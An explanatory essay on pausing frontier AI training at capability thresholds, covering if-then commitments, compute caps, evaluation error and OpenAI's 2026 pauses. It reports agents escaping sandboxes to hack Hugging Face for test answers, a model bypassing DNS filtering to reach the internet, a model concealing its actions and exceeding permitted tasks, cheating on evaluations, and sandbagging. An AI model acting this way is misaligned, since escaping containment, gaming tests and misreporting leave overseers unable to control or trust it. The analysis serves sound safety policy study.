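# Pausing AI Training at a Capability Threshold: The Case For and Against

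## What it means to pause training at a capability threshold

A pause at a capability threshold is a temporary stop to the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer or a government orders it when tests show that the model has reached, or may have reached, a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Training resumes once the developer has shown that agreed safeguards are in place.

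The idea of pausing at a capability threshold applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For several years it appeared mostly in company policies and open letters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted part of its training for two weeks, partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model might have crossed such a threshold, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

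### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building these models. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, they feed the data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Software adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

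Post-training turns the base model into something useful. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and software adjusts the weights toward attempts that score well. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The report's experts found that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A developer could therefore still make an existing base model much more capable under a rule that halted only pretraining.

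Engineers call one continuous stretch of this computation a training run. At intervals they save a copy of the weights, along with whatever else the software needs to continue. They can stop a run, keep the latest copy, and later resume by loading a saved copy back onto the chips. The developer loses time and any work done since the last save. A pause keeps the danger from the model at its current level but does not remove it, because anyone with access to the saved copy can still use the model with the abilities it had when the run stopped.

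Saved copies also let people test a model before it is finished. In an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described giving outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training, over several months before launch. A test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous or strategically important task is a capability evaluation.

Before a model is released, the developer's own staff use it for real work, a stage that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in closed computing environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move forward. Internal deployment can expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved in new ways during limited internal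 use. The company suspended staff access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Training also continues after release, since developers keep fine-tuning their models.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

People use the word "pause" for several different things.

| Measure | What sets it off | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tied to a date | A decision to stop now | Training above a stated level | The calendar |
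| Cap on computation | A planned run that exceeds the limit | Only the computation above the limit | Official approval, or a new limit |
| Pause at a capability threshold | A test result | Training of the model concerned, or of a wider class | Proof that safeguards work |
| Withheld release | A failed review before launch | The launch; training may go on | Better results, or a successor model |

The best-known request for a dated pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments to impose a moratorium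 if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. Other AI research could continue.

The letter contained no test for deciding whether a planned system would be more powerful than GPT-4, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how verification would work. It called for a pause of at least six months, but the signatories also wrote that powerful systems should wait until people could be confident of their safety, which could take far longer. They did not say which condition would take precedence if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready.

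None of the major AI companies heeded the 2023 call for a pause, CBS News later reported, and its most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Later appeals did not set a fixed period. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development should that ever become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This request is much more modest than the 2023 one, and it presupposes some way of recognising when a slowdown is necessary.

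A cap on computation does not require such a judgment about a particular model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would let developers train a general model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or with more than 10^12 weights, only if they could guarantee its safety. A computation cap is attractive because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up afterwards.

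Computation is only a rough measure of ability, and a fixed computation threshold becomes outdated. If one chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 of them reach 10^25 operations in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. Developers can also get more ability from less computation, for example by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

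A developer can also withhold a model's release after training it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in tests the model did not always disclose what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. But OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Withholding a release protects the public from a product, but it does little about a model that is dangerous even inside the company, which is the risk a training pause is meant to address.

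### The if-then form

Most threshold pauses are conditional promises, usually called if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's introductory essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

In the essay's detailed example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release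 the model or even store it, which in practice means stopping training when warning signs appear. Because nobody can run the real experiment, testers use easier substitutes. The promise can also include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model comes near X.

Part of the appeal is political. Someone who thinks X is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing except the cost of testing, while someone who expects X next year gets protection soon.

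Whether a developer has to stop, and for how long, depends on how the commitment is worded. Under the Carnegie version, a developer that has safeguards Y ready when its model reaches capability X never has to stop. Anthropic took roughly this position in August 2026, when it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* states a stricter version, in which development halts first and stays halted until the safeguards exist. It argues that companies should be pausing now, because models have already done, or nearly done, the things that a cautious person writing in 2020 would have listed as triggers.

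OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an example of such a rule, sets two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release and secure handling during development. Only the upper level, "Critical", can stop training. In cybersecurity, one route to Critical is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human involvement. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule does not require the safeguards to be installed before development resumes, although the framework elsewhere requires protection during development. An internal safety group makes the recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

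### An invented model, from test result to restart

Suppose a developer is training a model called Kestrel. A year ago the company published a rule that if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided, reinforcement learning stops until the company can contain the model. Testing that ability directly would be slow, so the evaluators built 40 practice networks that are somewhat easier than real ones and set the buffer at 10 successes.

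Every two weeks they test the latest saved copy. Kestrel breaks into 6 networks after six weeks of RL and 13 after eight weeks. After specialists spend four days giving it better tools and instructions, it breaks into 19. These results don't prove that Kestrel could defeat a real company's defences, but the evaluators can no longer exclude the possibility, which is all the rule requires.

The safety committee recommends a stop, and the chief executive, who could have refused, agrees. In a country with a suitable law, a regulator might have made the decision instead. Engineers end the run and store the week-eight copy securely. The company also has to decide what else to pause. It suspends staff use of Kestrel and halts RL on a smaller model built from the same base, but lets the pretraining of a successor continue. Its safety researchers keep running Kestrel in a sealed environment because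 they can't test the containment measures without it.

The stop costs money from the first day. Thousands of chips sit idle or move to less valuable work, and customers wait. A competitor two months behind keeps training. The company's policy may contain a competitor clause, which makes its promise depend on what rivals do. The Carnegie Endowment essay suggests an early version, under which a developer may drop its commitments if someone who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. If the competitor had also agreed to stop, each firm would need a way to verify that the other had done so. Any exemption in their agreement, such as one for military work, would give either firm a way to keep training.

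Kestrel's training can resume only if an outside team, given three weeks and full access to the model, fails to get it out of the rebuilt environment or past the monitors. The team gets the model out on the first attempt, so the engineers fix the gap and the three weeks start again. At the end of week fourteen the team fails, the committee approves the restart, and training resumes from the saved copy, with tests now every week.

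If the last fortnight of training had caused Kestrel to behave badly, the company might have gone back to the week-six copy. It might also have abandoned the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI did this with one model in September 2026 and only paused others. If the fault had been in the pretraining data, no late copy would have helped, and the company would have faced the cost of a new run from the beginning.

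A six-week pause in training may also delay Kestrel by less than six weeks. While Kestrel waited, researchers found a better training method and new chips arrived. This stored-up progress is called an overhang, and the company can use all of it on the day it restarts.

### The dispute

Few people in this debate deny that some models could be too dangerous to train without protection. They disagree about whether a narrow, temporary stop near a known danger is worthwhile when others may carry on. Supporters say that developers would stop only when there is evidence, and that the pause would give them time to build safeguards they would skip in a hurry. Opponents say that a careful developer that stops alone loses its lead to a less careful one; Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem in its headline. Countries reason the same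 way. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Even PauseAI, which wants countries to act at once, concedes that neither companies nor countries will pause for long while their rivals do not.

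## How evidence locates the threshold, and how it errs

Companies define their capability thresholds in phrases like "hardened targets" or "double the rate of progress". A test score alone can't establish that a model has crossed such a threshold, so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the description. OpenAI made such a judgment about cyberattacks in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one about automated research that November, based on very different evidence.

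### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI does not quantify "many" or "hardened". Its evaluators begin with automated tests and choose in advance, for each one, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. They can follow up with slower work by human experts and outside laboratories. The company's Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so a high score alone is not decisive.

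On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal results, and it suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

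By then, Astra had also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score means little if the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and it combined several operating-system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

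That is strong evidence about two products. Whether it covers "many" systems is a matter of judgment, and an outside test shows where people might disagree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", which shows a limit to their abilities. This does not refute the rating, because OpenAI does not define Critical by Irregular's categories.

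The best outside evidence came on December 1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It mainly concerns the route through new strategies and broad goals. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic and automated defences. AISI did not deliberately add a way in. Each model started with a network connection but no login, and its only goal was to recover the password hash of the research section's chief administrator. The hash is a scrambled password that an attacker can reuse.

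GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so the test separated models that the company had placed on opposite sides of the threshold. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both models.

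The evidence is weakest for the phrase "from start to finish". A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. But AISI believes the models can do more than it measured. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

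### Why "cannot rule out" comes before "has shown"

For 25 days OpenAI did not know whether Astra was at the Critical level. Under a rule that waits for proof, work on the model could have continued unchanged until September 1, or until December if the rule required outside confirmation as strong as AISI's. A rule worded "has shown" puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, while "cannot rule out" puts it on those who want to continue.

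The size of the gap depends on how precise the test is. Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 50, and each measurement could be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. Evaluators can no longer rule out danger once the model scores 35, because its true level might be 50, and they can't show danger until it scores 65. If training adds 5 points a month, the cautious rule takes effect six months before the other. With a test accurate to within 5 points, the trigger scores become 45 and 55, and the gap shrinks to two months.

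A developer under the cautious rule can delay its own pause by testing more precisely, which is a good incentive. A rule that demands proof rewards vague tests, since they never prove anything. But the cautious rule works poorly when tests become too easy for the best models, because evaluators can no longer rule anything out.

This has already happened to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and estimates the length of the software tasks they can complete. Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, which left little evidence for an upper limit. If a policy had set a threshold at 40 hours, the cautious rule would have stopped this model, although its true level might have been 10 hours.

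OpenAI's written rule requires less caution than the company showed in August. It calls for a halt only once a model has reached Critical, and a forecast that a model will reach Critical triggers only extra safeguards.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The danger is indirect because AI that speeds up the development of better models may bring every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone has prepared for.

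Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, the one that mattered in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capability at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely.

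Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computation, and its methods become 3 times as efficient. These gains multiply, so "effective" computation grows 9-fold that year. At double the pace, it would grow as much in one year as it normally does in two, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Doubling the pace therefore means squaring the yearly gain, from 9-fold to 81-fold. An 18-fold gain, twice the usual 9-fold, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. If computation still grows 3-fold a year, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of the previous 3-fold.

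Doubling the speed of the staff also doesn't double the speed of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that if AI made Anthropic's staff 4 times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which would leave the company just short of its threshold.

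### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

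Much of the case depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier company document gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had built but not released. In informal staff polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this number little weight. People answer such polls quickly, and individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

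METR also listed reasons its figure could be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where models improve fastest, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The cause of an acceleration is also hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing the research.

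Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*: unlike degrees of temperature, benchmark points have no constant size. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but one more point might be a trivial improvement or a huge one, so "twice as fast" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's wording, a year that delivers two years' progress, does not fully avoid the problem by counting in time, because somebody still has to work out where a second normal year would have led, which requires a scale with even steps. The objection weakens the precise figure of 1.9 more than it weakens METR's general finding, which also draws on interviews and other internal data.

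Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3, whether a threshold triggers depends on its wording. A rule requiring proof of a doubling would not have triggered, because the low end is well under 2, but a "cannot rule out" rule would have, probably some time earlier. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording lets the company act on a forecast. In a securities filing of November 2, it wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold and warned that its measurements arrive late, so it could fail to detect a sharp acceleration until afterward, as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

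Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had read the same evidence differently. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her comment that it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the line. Outsiders with the right data can check a claim that the acceleration has been observed, while a claim that it is expected depends on the company's own forecast. But a company that waits to observe the acceleration will act only after it has begun.

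OpenAI would not have reached its own comparable threshold on these numbers. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer moving at twice its old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far short of OpenAI's. The consequences also differ, since crossing Anthropic's threshold brings more safeguards and outside review but no automatic halt.

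### How tests go wrong

A test can miss an ability because the testers made too few attempts, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once can keep trying. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an older AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30 percent is the true success rate, a single attempt will fail 70 percent of the time. Three attempts will all fail about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and ten will all fail about 3 percent of the time.

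Evaluators also limit the computation a model may use on each attempt, and AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that raising these limits changes measured ability. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, gives them the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Evaluations can also overstate ability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill being tested.

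A model may also suspect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one evaluation a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96 percent of cases. This was an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave. Good behaviour in such a test is poor evidence if the model thinks someone is watching. A capability evaluation examines what a model can do, so suspicion undermines it only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96 percent figure does not show that Claude did so. OpenAI's framework proposes responding to sandbagging by either finding a way to draw out the model's full ability or assuming the worst that the results allow.

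Even a perfect test describes only the version of the model tested. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend. At that rate, task length grows by about 16 percent in one month and 56 percent in three. A developer that tests quarterly would need a buffer that covers at least the three months of growth to avoid passing the threshold between tests.

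Company reports are even slower. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition covered events only up to July 15. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October, so the last two came after the report's cut-off.

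That report also shows what can happen when developers assess their own models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company mentioned signs in it that its models were getting better at automated research. METR compared the public version with a private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

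METR (2026) had already judged that the previous edition of the report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to the review, Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse, and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

A developer has a motive to find that its model is below the threshold, because crossing it brings delay and expense. OpenAI did rate Astra Critical, and was delayed as a result. But OpenAI also made the judgment, announced on September 1, that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

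Outside review helps, though the developer usually controls the terms. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable if the details would speed up other developers, but the public can't judge whether they would.

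### Choosing the trigger point

When a test is imperfect, whoever sets the trigger also chooses which mistakes to make. In the test for the invented model Kestrel, evaluators count how many of 40 practice networks a model breaks into. Suppose developers run this test on 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous ability and 900 do not. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that score below the trigger, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that reach it.

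| Trigger score | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models missed | Needless pauses | Justified pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 70 |
| 15 of 40 | 15% | 8% | 15 | 72 | 85 |
| 10 of 40 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 180 | 95 |

Lowering the trigger from 20 to 15 catches 15 more dangerous models and causes 54 more needless pauses, or 3.6 for each additional dangerous model caught. Lowering it again to 10 catches 10 more dangerous models and causes 108 more needless pauses, or 10.8 for each. The right choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless pause. Someone who thinks a miss is 8 times as bad should choose 15, and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should choose 10.

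At a trigger of 10, about two-thirds of pauses (180 of 275) are needless. The trigger might still be the right one, even though opponents could truthfully say that most alarms were false. The share of needless pauses also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, about 95 percent of pauses at the same trigger would be needless.

A second, slower examination improves the tradeoff between needless pauses and missed dangerous models. Suppose developers pause at a score of 10, and experts then study each paused model, clearing 90 percent of the harmless ones and mistakenly clearing 5 percent of the dangerous ones. After the examination, 18 needless pauses remain, the same number as with a trigger of 20, but developers miss about 10 dangerous models instead of 30. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra, acting first on preliminary results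 and studying the model afterwards.

The arithmetic holds only if the two examinations fail for unrelated reasons, which would not be true if models were sandbagging. If 20 of the 100 dangerous models detected both examinations and deliberately underperformed, the number missed would rise from about 10 to about 28. Lowering the trigger would not help much against a model that can stay below any score its testers choose.

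### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers have preferred to count the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, partly because a model's behavior cannot disguise it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. The figure can be roughly predicted before a run, and using it requires no tests of the model and no agreement on what "hardened" means. It also spares small companies, which cannot afford runs of that size.

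The link between computation and ability keeps weakening, in large part because of reinforcement learning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that leading models' scores rose during 2025 from about 5 to about 25 percent on a very hard expert exam, and from about 10 to 25 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

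California's law counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total training computation, but it may add little. Suppose pretraining took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning added 1 × 10^25. The total is then 9 × 10^25, still under California's limit, even if the model learned to break into networks during the last ninth of the computation.

A fixed limit also becomes too high as training methods improve. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked case, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. To keep stopping that ability, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would cover more developers whose models are harmless. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace while the growth of its training computation did not speed up, so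 a regulator who watched only FLOP would have missed the change.

An index of measured capability, such as Epoch AI's or Anthropic's version, did register the change. Epoch AI's index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. It reflects gains from any source, including reinforcement learning and better methods. But nobody can calculate a model's score before training it, the developer usually runs the tests, and the score has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks, including sandbagging and a shortage of hard enough tasks. The score also averages over many skills, so a model could improve sharply at hacking and only slightly overall. The Critical level therefore needs tests of hacking itself.

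Computation is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to stop. A regulator could require capability evaluations of every model above a fairly low FLOP figure and use the results to decide whether training pauses. A figure that is too low leads to some unnecessary testing, while one that is too high lets a dangerous model go untested. As methods improve, any fixed figure tends to become too high.

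## What stops when a developer pauses: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's August finding about Astra led to restrictions on that one model. Between July and October 2026, the company also stopped other work on its frontier models, mostly because models had accessed the internet during tests or training when they were supposed to be offline. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself and never stopped all its work.

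| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about July 19 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | New controls, with a review of each job |
| From August 7 | Tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Each job had to meet the rules |
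| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Both of the above, and fast internal progress | RL on the newest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| On hold by August 18 | Doubts about alignment | The largest planned RL run | More evidence of alignment |
| September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A confirmed fix and more attack tests |

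### July: the halt after Hugging Face

An agent is a model that uses tools and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from other systems. In July, agents taking a hacking test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Most of this activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

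OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. Agents first reached the internet in late May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Security staff rebuilt the shared software service that the agents had been exploiting, and testing resumed, but the agents were online again by July 8. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until July 19, when a security alert prompted it to do so.

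OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, delayed its frontier RL runs and paused a broad class of inference (running a model to produce output). The pause covered frontier models in the research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Such a pause also stops RL on any task that needs those tools, because the model has to run to attempt the task. Customers could keep using released models, which run elsewhere.

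OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time. Some were still waiting for upgrades in late August. Separately, OpenAI had disclosed on July 20 that it had suspended staff access to its model for long tasks.

### August: limits on Astra and two weeks without RL

OpenAI's security rules for Astra, which applied from August 7, included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Work that already complied could continue. By August 18, some Astra training and testing had met the standard, but a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the secure environments first.

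The August 18 post also announced a wider stop, a two-week pause in RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and extend its monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, and describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The announcement covered only RL, so the company could also keep pretraining future base models.

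It is unclear how far the Astra finding caused this stop. OpenAI cited it alongside the July incident and rapid progress in its research, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If the two-week stop had ended by August 18, as OpenAI's use of the past tense suggests, it began by August 4, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Early test results might still have contributed. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when its normal pace would return, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which cites The Guardian.

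OpenAI also did not say in either August announcement which person or committee had made the decision. Under its framework, company leaders were to make the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. No outside body had ordered a stop. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of the leading AI companies a week earlier to demand one, but his letter had no legal force.

### What happened to the largest run

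OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. It wanted to see how models behaved in the smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment (models doing what their developers intend). Heath (*Will Anthropic slow down?*, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "various degrees of misalignment". Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety and alignment work, as saying that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

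The last dated statement that the run was on hold is from August 26. In October OpenAI announced that it had restarted RL on its "frontier models", a category that could include this run. The company may have started the run then, scaled it down or cancelled it, but does not appear to have said which. Training did continue, because AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1, but nothing public connects that model to the run.

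In its August posts, OpenAI did not give the run's size, a planned start date or a test result that would allow the run to begin. Since the run was only planned, holding it meant postponing a date that nobody outside the company knew, so outsiders cannot tell a safety hold of this kind from an ordinary delay.

### September: eleven days

On September 20, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the model sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

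This breach was much smaller than July's but led to a wider stop. OpenAI halted the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based inference for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. It abandoned training the model responsible, even though the scoring in that run had already penalised the behaviour. The pause did not cover customers' versions, which run in separate environments.

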